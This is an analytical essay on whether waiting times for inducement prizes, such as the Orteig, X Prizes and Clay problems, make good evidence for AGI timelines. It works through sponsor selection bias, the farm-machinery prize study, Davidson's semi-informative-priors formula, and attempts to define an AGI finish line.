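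They nevertheless forecast a 41 percent chance that P versus NP, one of Clay's four remaining problems, would be solved by 2024. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. The forecast matches a constant hazard of 1 percent a year over the 53 years from 1971, when the computer scientist Stephen Cook stated the problem (1 − e^(−0.53) is 0.41). But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a proof. At a constant hazard, those years don't affect the chance of a solution in the remaining 12, which is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. If they reached 41 percent this way, they calculated the chance of a solution within 53 years of the problem being posed, but a forecaster in 2012 needed the chance for the remaining 12. The same mistake is easy to make with any prize that has already stood for decades.

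Clay's seven problems provide a small test of the 117-year half-life. With that half-life, each problem would have had a 15 percent chance of being proved between 2000 and late 2026, so we would expect about one proof. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, there were three, and the chance of three or more is about 7 percent. If it doesn't, there were two, and the chance of two or more is 27 percent, which is unremarkable. But both proofs of 2026 relied heavily on AI systems that did not exist when mathematicians solved the conjectures on either Wikipedia list, so a half-life estimated from those older cases is probably too long for the four problems that remain.

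## Are prize targets a fair sample of technological goals?

Prize targets are a skewed sample of technological goals, mostly in ways that make waits look short. Sponsors choose feats they think somebody can perform within a few years, and the offer may bring the feat forward. Applying the half-life of roughly 25 years from the twelve prizes to a goal with no prize will therefore probably give too early a date. The size of the error depends on how well sponsors judge difficulty and how much a prize speeds up the work.

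### How sponsors choose a target

XPRIZE, which says it has launched 30 competitions in 30 years, asked the public for new ideas in 2025 and published its judging questions. One was whether a goal is "audacious & achievable" and whether the designer can "dial" the competition's parameters to make it so. If a goal seems too hard, the designer can, for example, lower the required height or shorten the distance before the prize is announced. XPRIZE has also looked for goals that teams could reach in three to eight years, because it thought anything quicker was too easy.

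In *Using Incentive Prizes to Drive Creativity, Innovation and Breakthroughs*, X Prize founder Diamandis (2009) argues that an idea fails at once if the public doesn't find it credible on first hearing. He wants sponsors to announce goals that the press and possible entrants already think achievable, so he announced the 1996 spaceflight prize with twenty astronauts and the head of NASA on stage. Sponsors who follow this advice will leave out goals that most engineers consider hopeless, presumably including many that would take fifty years or more.

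Public bodies use similar tests. At the workshop that the National Academies reported on, a former European Commission official listed "achievability within a reasonable time frame" among the Commission's criteria. The US National Institutes of Health wanted ambitious goals with a relatively short time frame. Nesta, the British foundation whose prize team became Challenge Works, did not mention time in its five questions, but it asked whether a prize would speed up progress and whether the solutions would sell afterwards. A NASA official said that more than 90 percent of the agency's 300-odd challenges had produced usable solutions. The figure is self-reported and covers many small tasks, but a sponsor with such a success rate is mostly asking for things that somebody already nearly knows how to do.

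One common criterion for choosing targets has the opposite effect. XPRIZE asks whether a field is stuck and whether ordinary business will fail to solve the problem. A goal that a large industry is already pursuing makes a poor prize target, and XPRIZE cancelled its genome prize for that reason. Prize targets therefore include many feats that nobody had a commercial reason to attempt, such as hovering by muscle power. This criterion makes the prize record overstate the wait for a goal that companies are spending heavily to reach.

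### How well sponsors judged the difficulty

Sponsors may try to choose easy targets but misjudge how hard they are. A sponsor's first deadline is the longest it planned to wait, so comparing that deadline with the date the target was reached is a rough test of the sponsor's judgement.

| Prize | First deadline, counted from the offer | Time until somebody met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Channel (*Daily Mail*) | Under 3 months | 0.8 years |
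| Hearst | 1 year | 8 or 9 years |
| CATS (a small private rocket) | 2 years | Unmet when the offer lapsed |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | About 2 years | About 3 years |
| Orteig | 5 years | 8 years |
| Google Lunar | 5.3 years for the full sum | More than 19 years |
| Wolfskehl | 99 years | 86.2 years |

Six of the seven targets were not reached by their first deadline. The exception is Wolfskehl's, which allowed almost a century. The pattern may be a little exaggerated, because prizes that had to be renewed make better stories than prizes won on time. But that is unlikely to explain all of it, and the pattern suggests that sponsors pick targets they believe are near and often underestimate how long they will take to reach.

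The X Prizes follow the same pattern. The Ansari prize took 8.4 years, just over the foundation's preferred maximum, though it came first and may have inspired the rule. The foundation launched its automotive prize in March 2008 and paid the winners two and a half years later, in September 2010. The lunar target is still unmet, and the genome contest never took place. None of the four prizes was won in three to eight years. Choosing achievable targets therefore shortens the recorded waits by less than the sponsors' guidance implies.

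### The farm-machinery prizes of 1839 to 1939

To measure whether prizes speed up invention, a researcher needs many prizes and a way to estimate what would have happened without them. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (*Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, 2011) found both in the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England. The Society held a show in a different town almost every year and announced the following year's prizes in advance. Its engineers tested the machines, for example by cutting corn on a working farm. Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 inventions and won 1,986 awards.

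The three economists sorted the inventions and more than 900,000 British patents into categories, such as ploughs and dairy equipment. They then checked whether a category attracted more entrants and patents in years when the Society had offered more money or medals for it. They compared each category with itself over time, allowing for its long-term trend and for anything that affected all categories in the same year.

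Their biggest worry was that the Society might have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already active. They could address this for 1856 to 1872 because in 1855 the Society had fixed a three-year rotation of tillage, then harvesting, then preparing crops and animal feed. A burst of invention was unlikely to follow the same cycle by chance.

| Change in the rewards on offer | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 | Patents later renewed, 1856–1872 |
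|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much money | 7% more | Under 1% more | No clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | 12% more | 8% more | 18% more |
| One more gold medal | 53% more | 16% more | 23% more |

The last column counts only patents whose owners paid £50 to keep them in force after three years, a sign that the patents were worth something.

Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals mattered more than money. The prize money was about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, while a manufacturer could advertise a medal for years. But the Society often offered medals and money in the same field, so their effects are hard to separate. When they included both in one calculation, the effect of a gold medal on entrants fell to 22 percent and its effect on renewed patents to 15 percent, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Its effect on all patents held up better,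 at 12 percent.

A further weakness of the result for patents is that the prizes had no detectable effect on patents over the whole century. If the Society had favoured busy fields outside the rotation years, the prizes should have looked more effective in those years than under the rotation. Inventors had longer notice under the rotation, which may explain the difference. The economists also raise the possibility that inventors who knew their category's turn was coming held back their work until then, in which case some of the extra patents were only delayed ones.

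They found no sign that inventors had simply moved from one field to another. Among inventors who entered more than once, a prize did not noticeably raise the odds of switching category. Gold medals were also associated with more patents from people who never entered the contests, perhaps because those people learned from the announcement where farmers needed better machines.

These were best-entry contests, so they have no waiting times, but the results give a rough idea of how much a prize might shorten one. If the yearly chance of success rises in proportion to the number of patents, an 8 percent rise would shorten the average wait by 7 percent, and a 23 percent rise would shorten it by 19 percent. A half-life of 25 years with a prize would then be 27 to 31 years without one. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty from having only twelve prizes.

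### What is known about modern prizes

*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a 2022 review by the research group Rethink Priorities, found no study other than *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on the amount of innovation. The reviewers trusted the direction of its result but doubted that findings about Victorian farm machinery applied well to modern prizes. In a July 2026 survey of the research, Challenge Works described the evidence on whether prizes cause innovation as "still emerging". Challenge Works is in the business of running prizes and would gain from a stronger claim, so this admission is fairly believable.

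The automotive prize is the best-studied recent example. It offered $10 million for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol and be built in quantity. For *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) observed the contest, interviewed the teams and surveyed them repeatedly. They compared their findings with economic theory and with the claims of prize advocates.

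According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles and together spent far more than the purse. Three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many entrants said that winning was not an important reason for taking part, and that they wanted publicity, new customers or fun. The organisers had planned one class of vehicle and one race, but later split the contest into two divisions and added two more races. Murray thought such changes almost inevitable. They make it harder to measure how long a prize's target took to reach, because the target may change during the contest.

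Scientific American's *Automotive X PRIZE Winners Take a Victory Lap through New York City* reports that three teams met the challenge. The study had no comparison group, so it can show that a prize attracted effort but not that the effort produced an efficient car sooner. Two months after the awards, the US government rated Nissan's electric Leaf, a mass-produced car developed outside the contest, at the equivalent of 99 miles per gallon. So at least one large company was close to the prize's target for its own reasons.

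Advocates often cite the money that prizes attract, but these figures are unreliable too. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* quotes two estimates of what teams spent on the Ansari prize, one ten times the purse and the other forty times. The reviewers guessed that a typical large prize attracts two to ten times its value, and warned that researchers may have neglected prizes that attracted little money. More spending need not bring an earlier result, since 26 teams may each solve the same problem separately.

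A 2021 dissertation by Sigurdson, which the same review summarises, did have a comparison group. It followed more than 1,600 scientists, some of whom had taken part in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge. Over the next ten years, participants worked with 31 percent more distinct co-authors a year than similar scientists who had not taken part. This is good evidence that the contest changed how people worked, but it doesn't show when anything was invented.

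### Khan's case against prizes

Zorina Khan, an economic historian at Bowdoin College, has studied prize-giving societies in Britain, France and the United States in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* summarises her finding that most of these societies became disillusioned with prizes, and that most of the prizes they offered were never awarded. Judges made inconsistent decisions. Inventors with valuable ideas took out patents and sold their products, while those whose inventions would not sell applied for prizes. The winning inventions were therefore a poor sample of the important inventions of their time.

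If Khan is right, the prize record is biased as evidence about timing. It contains too few of the most important goals, because the market was already rewarding people who reached them. It also contains too few failures, since four of its twelve prizes are unclaimed, a much smaller share than she found.

Her argument is weaker for modern prizes. In the cases where she found the worst entrants, inventors had to choose between a patent and a prize, whereas most winners today can have both. Brunt and colleagues also describe a society that judged strictly but still awarded three quarters of the money it announced. But her point about low-value targets fits several well-known prizes. Nobody needed a human-powered helicopter, so the slow progress towards one is a poor guide to how long a useful machine of similar difficulty would take.

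### How to read a waiting time

A recorded wait can mean different things depending on what the prize did. A hypothetical goal might need 30 years of ordinary work from the day someone first states it clearly.

| What the prize does | When the sponsor offers it | Recorded wait | Correction for a similar goal with no prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the pace of work | At the start | 15 years | Multiply by two |
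| Draws attention to work already under way | After 24 years | 6 years | Add the 24 years before the offer |
| Nothing | At the start | 30 years | None |

The Sikorsky prize may belong in the top row, at least after the sponsor raised the prize money. The Poincaré conjecture belongs in the middle row, because Perelman had begun work before Clay offered its prize. The Wolfskehl Prize probably belongs in the bottom row, since the money seems to have had little to do with Wiles's work. Someone compiling a list of prizes seldom knows which row applies, and a prize may change rows over time.

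Prizes for goals that people are already working on are the most troublesome case, because the earlier work changes the recorded wait the most and the dates don't show it. Multiplying the recorded waits by a correction factor would not fix this. The compiler has to judge when serious work began, which removes the main advantage of having a posting date.

A prize can also make a goal take longer to reach. Inventors may hold back a result until the contest, as some farm-machinery makers perhaps did. *A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes* (2018) presents a model in which competition for patents favours speed over quality and a prize can correct this. A sponsor who demands quality may get a better machine than the patent system would have produced, but later than the first crude one would have appeared. Because of both effects, the recorded times overstate how long a goal would take without a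 prize. These effects are probably smaller than those in the other direction, since few inventors can hold back a result for years.

### Are the failures still on the record?

A defender of the prize record can reply that the chosen targets are at least on record, including those nobody reached in time. A historian who lists great inventions from memory will mostly remember the ones that worked, but a sponsor announces a prize before anyone knows the outcome. Hearst's offer is in the newspapers of 1910 whether or not anybody crossed America in time, so anyone can go back to the announcements and count the failures.

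This reply is sound for announced targets, but it doesn't cover those that sponsors considered and rejected. When XPRIZE drops an idea because nobody could achieve it in time, there is no announcement date from which to measure how long the goal took. The hardest goals are excluded from the sample this way, and they cannot be recovered from the public record.

Even for announced prizes, the usual lists are very incomplete. AI Impacts' summary includes six X Prizes, while XPRIZE now counts 30 competitions. By the time of the 2019 National Academies workshop, the European Commission had run 24 prizes and the US health department had run 90. Most of these were probably contests that rewarded the best entry, but nobody seems to have sorted them by type.

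Lists also favour large prizes. A McKinsey survey of 219 prizes and Rethink Priorities' list both start at $100,000. At the sums originally offered, that minimum would exclude Hearst's, Orteig's and Wolfskehl's prizes and the first Kremer prize. Large prizes that nobody won are easier to find than small ones. The $50 million America's Space Prize, for a private craft that could carry people into orbit, expired in 2010 without a winner. It is on Rethink Priorities' list but not in AI Impacts' summary, which also omits the CATS Prize.

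Nobody knows how many small expired prizes are missing, but their effect can be estimated. Adding ten forgotten prizes to the twelve, each of which lapsed after two years, would raise the half-life from 25 years to 27. Adding fifty would raise it to 34. A short offer that lapses is weak evidence of how hard its target was, so it would take many of them to change the answer much.

Forgotten wins would matter much more. Adding ten prizes that were each won after two years would cut the half-life to 12 years. At least one win is missing from the lists. In 1904 two French sponsors offered 50,000 francs for the first aeroplane to fly a one-kilometre circuit, and Henri Farman won the prize in January 1908, but it is neither among the twelve nor in AI Impacts' summary. For prizes that sponsors announced, the gaps in the lists could therefore make the typical wait look too long as easily as too short.

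## Do precise targets give better evidence than a vague ambition such as AGI?

Prizes have more exact dates than a vague ambition does, but most of their targets are very unlike AGI. Forecasting AGI from a past goal requires knowing how long the goal took and whether it was similar enough to AGI for that time to be a guide. For the large technological projects most similar to AGI, the start and end dates depend heavily on who chooses them.

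### Exact dates against close resemblance

Moving Harrison's win from 1764 to 1773 raises the half-life of the twelve prizes only from 25.4 years to 26.1. The end date for the history of flight is less certain. Someone counting from 1900 could stop in 1903, when the Wright brothers first flew, or in 1969, when astronauts landed on the Moon, so the wait could be 3 years or 69. A list of prizes can also include targets nobody reached, while histories of technology tend to leave out failed projects.

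The case against using prizes as evidence about AGI starts with how AGI is defined. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, is the main attempt to estimate from past cases when AGI will arrive. It defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A prize rewards a single feat, usually whatever it costs. Lindbergh had to reach Paris only once, and Paul Allen could spend more than twice the Ansari purse to win it. AGI on Davidson's definition could arrive gradually, as thousands of specialised programs, so there might be no particular day when anyone saw it happen.

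Prize sponsors choose targets they think are near. Most contestants have small budgets, whereas AI companies spend far more on their research than any prize has ever paid.

How closely past goals resemble AGI probably matters more than how exactly they can be dated. Among the twelve prizes, those for flight and spaceflight had a half-life of 11 years and the others had one of 49 years, so choosing the wrong kind of prize could make an estimate wrong by a factor of more than four. The disputed dates changed the combined half-life by only a few percent. Unlike dates, though, resemblance to AGI can't be checked until AGI exists, so a forecaster who gives up exact dates for closer resemblance is relying on an untested judgement.

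### Davidson's four reference classes

Davidson asked what someone should have believed in 2021 after being isolated since 1956, when the Dartmouth meeting founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do.

He looked for groups of past cases that suggested a first-year chance, the probability that the first year of serious research would produce AGI. The table lists the four groups and how informative he rated each one.

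| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; estimates of 1 in 300 and 1 in 50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Other technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
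| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The class of transformative developments has only two members, the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years would make another very unlikely in any given year. Davidson instead assumed that the chance rises with the pace of technological progress, which has been much faster in recent centuries, and so reached the higher limit of 1 in 130.

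He used the technologies of 2020 to check his method. If one serious field's goal deserves a fair chance of success, so do the goals of other fields. He supposed that ten fields were each trying to build a transformative technology, and he expected fewer than 0.5 successes in total over ten years. Giving each field a first-year chance much above 1 in 100 would imply more successes than that.

The conjectures come from Bergal's work for AI Impacts, and their half-life of 117 years corresponds to the 1 in 170, or 0.6 percent, chance of being solved each year. Davidson wrote that the data for this class "is better than for any other" but doubted that solving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. He gave the most weight to the ambitious technologies, although their dates are the hardest to defend.

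He called all four arguments fairly weak and did not combine them with a formula. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure, and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### How he dated eleven technologies

Davidson's figure for the ambitious technologies is based on 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. The supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists their start and end years. It gives two end dates for DNA, and counting both reproduces the 11 examples, the 75-year median and the supplement's average of 78 years.

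| Field | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1930, strong nuclear force unknown | 1945, atom bomb | 15 |
| DNA, basic mechanism | 1927, role in heredity unknown | 1957, link from DNA to proteins understood | 30 |
| Antibiotics | 1900, treatment mostly folklore | 1962, most of today's classes found | 62 |
| Flight | 1900, no controlled powered flight | 1969, Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
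| Computing | 1945, first general-purpose digital computer | 2015, over 3 billion people online | 70 |
| Particle physics | 1895, electron unknown | 1970, standard model | 75 |
| Electrification | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Chemistry | 1789, Lavoisier's list of elements | 1871, Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| DNA, editing and synthesis | 1927 | 2020 | 93 |
| Solar power | 1881, first panel | 2017, 2.6 percent of the world's electricity | 136 |
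| Steam power | 1712, first commercial engine | 1860, 80 percent of US power | 148 |

Most of these end dates mark achievements that nobody was aiming for at the start. Physicists in 1895 were not trying to reach the standard model, the present theory of particles and the forces between them (except gravity), because they had not discovered most of what it describes. Nobody in 1881 set out to produce 2.6 percent of the world's electricity from sunlight, and a historian could as easily have chosen 1 percent or 10 percent as the endpoint.

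Four of the durations, for computing, electrification, solar power and steam, also start when the technology already existed, so they measure how long it took to spread. Without those four, the median falls to 69 years and the average to 61. Spread is somewhat relevant to AGI, because Davidson's definition requires AGI to be cheap. But he asked when somebody would first build it, and the other seven cases are better for answering that.

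Every example is also a success. Davidson acknowledged this selection bias and cut his conservative estimate by a factor of three to allow for it. He argues that a field making no progress would not attract serious researchers for decades, so the survival of AI research suggests that it belongs with the successes. This is weak evidence, because physicists have worked on nuclear fusion power stations since the 1950s and none exists yet. A list of prizes would include fusion as a censored case, with a wait of more than 70 years so far, but it is missing from these examples.

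The supplement gives another reason for caution, which is that fields may achieve more by exploring freely than by pursuing a goal named in advance. If so, the history of great inventions makes named goals such as AGI look easier than they are. Prize targets are always named in advance, so the prize record is the better guide on this point.

### The formula

Davidson adapted Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession to turn a first-year chance into a forecast. Laplace used the rule to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow after it has risen on N days. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives a probability of (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2).

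Laplace's rule gives absurd results when applied to AGI with each year since 1956 as a trial. It puts the chance of success at 50 percent in the first year and 91 percent in the first ten years. The results also depend on how long a trial lasts. The ten-year figure is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials.

Davidson kept the one imaginary success but allowed more imaginary failures. If the first-year chance is 1/N, there are N − 1 of them. After n real years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n), so the chance of another failure is (N − 1 + n) ÷ (N + n). Multiplying this across the next m years cancels every term except the first numerator and the last denominator:

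chance of m more failures = (N − 1 + n) ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

chance of success in the next m years = m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

For AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, N is 300, n is the 64 years since 1956, and m is 16. The probability is 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16) = 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2 percent. Without the 64 years of failure, it would have been 16 ÷ 315, or 5.1 percent. The difference is small because someone who starts out expecting a goal to take centuries learns little from the first 64 years.

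Davidson's best guess for the first-year chance of AGI was a third of 1 percent. *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* gives it as 4 percent, but that is roughly his chance of AGI by 2036.

In this formula, the yearly chance of success falls as failures accumulate, because each one suggests that the goal is harder than it looked. Davidson's best data came from conjectures with a half-life of 117 years, which means a chance of about 1 in 170 every year if the hazard is constant. When he used 1 in 170 as the first-year chance in the formula, an even chance of success took 169 years instead of 117.

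### Putting in the prize record

The twelve prizes had a hazard of 2.7 percent a year, or about 1 in 37. The table uses that figure and several others as the first-year chance and keeps Davidson's other assumptions.

| Source of the first-year chance | First-year chance | AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's lowest preferred value | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Davidson's central value | 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
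| Mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 6.4% |
| The five prizes outside flight and spaceflight | 1 in 71 | 11% |
| All twelve prizes | 1 in 37 | 14% |
| The seven prizes for flight and spaceflight | 1 in 16 | 17% |
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 2 | 20% |

The prize figures are about three times Davidson's central estimate, but they vary less than the hazards used to calculate them. The flight hazard is more than four times the hazard for the other five prizes, yet it raises the chance only from 11 to 17 percent. The increase is small because, when the first-year chance is high, most of the denominator is the 64 years of failure and the 16 years still to come, which are the same in every row.

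The formula also assumes that the forecaster is unsure how hard the goal is. If the forecaster knew that AGI, like the prize targets, had a constant 2.7 percent chance of being reached each year, past failures would not change the forecast, and the chance of reaching AGI within 16 years would be 35 percent. But a target with that yearly chance has only about a one in six chance of staying unmet for 64 years, which is a reason to doubt that AGI's yearly chance is that high.

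A high first-year chance makes the starting date matter more, as the next table shows.

| Year in which AGI research began | Chance by 2036 at 1 in 300 | Chance by 2036 at 1 in 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain became affordable | 4.8% | 22% |
| 1956, Dartmouth | 4.2% | 14% |
| 1945, first digital computer | 4.1% | 13% |
| 1650, when philosophers tried to write reasoning in symbols | 2.3% | 3.8% |

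AGI has no clear date when it was first posed as a goal, so Davidson's formula needs an assumed one. Moving that date from 1650 to 2000 only doubles his central estimate, but it raises the estimate based on prizes almost sixfold. Using the prize hazard in his formula therefore makes the answer depend more on the missing date, and knowing the exact dates of the prizes does not fix this.

Davidson thought that counting every year equally was misleading, since technology advanced so slowly in the distant past. When he started the count in 5000 BC but weighted each year by its technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and his central estimate fell to 3.1 percent.

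### Why 4.2 percent is not a forecast

The formula leaves out everything that AI systems have done. The person in isolation since 1956 would not know that a computer had beaten the world chess champion or scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Davidson described his result as a starting point to adjust in light of such evidence. He also wrote that his method is less useful when people can measure how far along they are, or when clear warning signs appear before anyone reaches the goal. He thought progress towards AGI was too hard to measure. People can measure much more now, but they still disagree about how much progress towards AGI the measurements show.

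The 4.2 percent figure is also based on the assumption that each calendar year is equally likely to bring success. But the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4 percent in a typical field. When Davidson defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, his central estimate rose to 8 percent. When he defined trials by increases in the computing used to build the largest systems, it rose to 15 percent. A weighted average, with some allowance for AGI being impossible, came to about 8 percent, within a range from 1 to 18. In his summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he stressed that other people would have made different judgements and reached somewhat different probabilities.

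The same objection applies to the prizes' 2.7 percent hazard, which gives 1927 the same weight as the years when nobody tried for Orteig's prize.

Davidson calculated that his 8 percent would fall to 4.6 percent if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, simply because five of the sixteen years would have passed. His method does not account for AI progress during those years, which was fast enough to make many people expect AGI sooner.

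Davidson also admitted that his judgements might not change if AGI were defined to be slightly easier or harder to reach. A small change to a prize's target can matter a great deal, as a lower height would have in the Sikorsky competition. A method that gives the same answer for two different versions of a goal can't closely predict when either will be reached.

### What counts as a first trial?

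A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that AGI has no clear-cut first trial. They also called the whole model worthless because it implies that researchers are in the same position after every failed year. The commenter argued that attempts at any invention have almost no chance of success until the necessary materials and knowledge exist, and that success then becomes nearly certain within a short time.

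Another commenter replied by citing Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, in which he tried thousands of plant materials that each had roughly the same small chance of working. The critic answered that Edison's search was the last short stage of a much longer effort. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric lamp in hundreds of years. Humphry Davy made a short-lived one early in the nineteenth century, and dozens of designs came before Edison's.

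The critic is right about the light bulb, and several prizes had similar histories. Several aeroplanes could cross the Atlantic in 1927, when none could have in 1910. But the critic's argument relies on hindsight about when the threshold came. In 1956, or even 2020, nobody knew how many obstacles remained before AGI, and Davidson's yearly chance describes a forecaster's uncertainty about that number.

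He defends his simple formula partly by defining a trial as a year of sustained effort by a serious research field, so a year in which everyone gave up would not count. Anyone who thinks success was impossible in the first decade can start the count in 1966. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. In these, the chance of success is very low at first, higher for some decades, then slowly falls again. After 20 to 50 years, their results were within a factor of two of the simple formula's, because by then only one step might be left in any of the models.

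That agreement holds only for somebody who has no idea how many steps remain. In Davidson's appendix, Laplace's generous assumptions give a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if one step is left, but only 0.8 percent if three unrelated steps are left and researchers have failed at all three since 1956. So Davidson has a good answer to the complaint that a constant chance is unrealistic. His answer to the complaint about the first trial is weaker, because his definition of a trial still requires somebody to decide when AI became a serious field, and that decision changes the result a lot when the first-year chance is high.

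### Attempts to give AGI a finish line

If AGI had a condition as exact as Kremer's figure of eight, we could at least tell when it had been reached. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two well-known questions intended to set such a condition.

The easier question asks when a "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known. One system must do all of the following:

- pass a conversation test of the kind that would win Loebner's silver medal
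- score at least 90 percent on questions that require working out what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, having seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

It must be a single system in the sense that it could, for example, explain its answers to the mathematics questions.

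The harder question, about the first "general" AI system, has different conditions. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, and must have the robotic skills to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. It must also average 90 percent on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-style programming problems on the first attempt.

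Both questions were still open in the summer of 2026. The easier one shows how an exact condition can become outdated. It names the test used in Loebner's contest, which nobody runs now that the contest has stopped, though GPT-4.5's result in 2025 arguably met its standard. It also limits how many SAT papers a system may have trained on, to prevent memorising. Companies now train their models on a large part of the internet and seldom disclose what they used, so it might be impossible to prove that a system good enough for an Olympiad gold medal qualifies.

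The harder question has a different weakness, which is that its criteria don't match Davidson's definition. That definition covers only cognitive tasks, so a system could meet it without building a model car. Another system could build the car and pass the exams but be unable to run a company, which Davidson gave as an example of what AI could not yet do. The two definitions could be met many years apart, so they need separate forecasts.

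The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, and counts AGI as having arrived when most of the panel agree that it has. This avoids outdated tests, because panellists can consider whatever AI does by then. The drawback, as with Clay's requirement that mathematicians generally accept a proof, is that the date records when opinion changed, which may be well after the event. The date also depends on who is on the panel. In the spring of 2026 the panellists were still forecasting it.

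Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its board was to decide when the company had built it. The board therefore had a stake in its own decision, since declaring AGI would have cut off Microsoft's access to that technology.

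In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This is probably the easiest of these targets to check, since an accountant could date it, but it has the least to do with AGI. A company can make large profits from a product that falls far short of human ability, and a system could equal people at every mental task while its owner lost money.

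Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 even if AGI came first, and its rights to certain research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever was sooner. A revision in April 2026 apparently made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technical progress. With billions of dollars at stake, the companies increasingly preferred fixed dates to a milestone they might dispute.

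### From "when" to "does this count?"

Precise targets have shifted part of the debate about AGI from when it will arrive to whether a given result counts as AGI. In 2025 a program passed a five-minute version of Turing's test, but few researchers concluded that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize would not call GPT-6 Astra AGI after its near-perfect score.

Most flight prizes caused no argument about whether the goal had been reached, because the feat was itself the goal. Orteig wanted somebody to fly between New York and Paris, and Lindbergh did. Loebner's medals, the ARC puzzles and the Metaculus conditions are stand-ins for a general ability that nobody can test directly, so when a program meets one of them, people can still ask whether it has the ability or only passed the test.

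Precise targets are still more useful to a forecaster than a vague ambition. People who disagree about AGI can agree that a program was taken for human in 73 percent of conversations in a particular study, and can forecast when another will pass for human for two hours. A list of such targets, with the dates each was set and met, would give the same kind of evidence about AI that prizes give about aircraft. It would not show how many such targets add up to AGI.

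Davidson's formula also depends on whether AGI already exists, because it uses the number of years in which researchers have failed to build it. Most people would count 2026 as a year of failure, which makes n 70 and gives a 2.6 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at his central value, or 8.6 percent with the prize hazard. But if Greg Brockman of OpenAI is right that this period was the creation of AGI, the years of failure have already ended and the formula has nothing left to predict.
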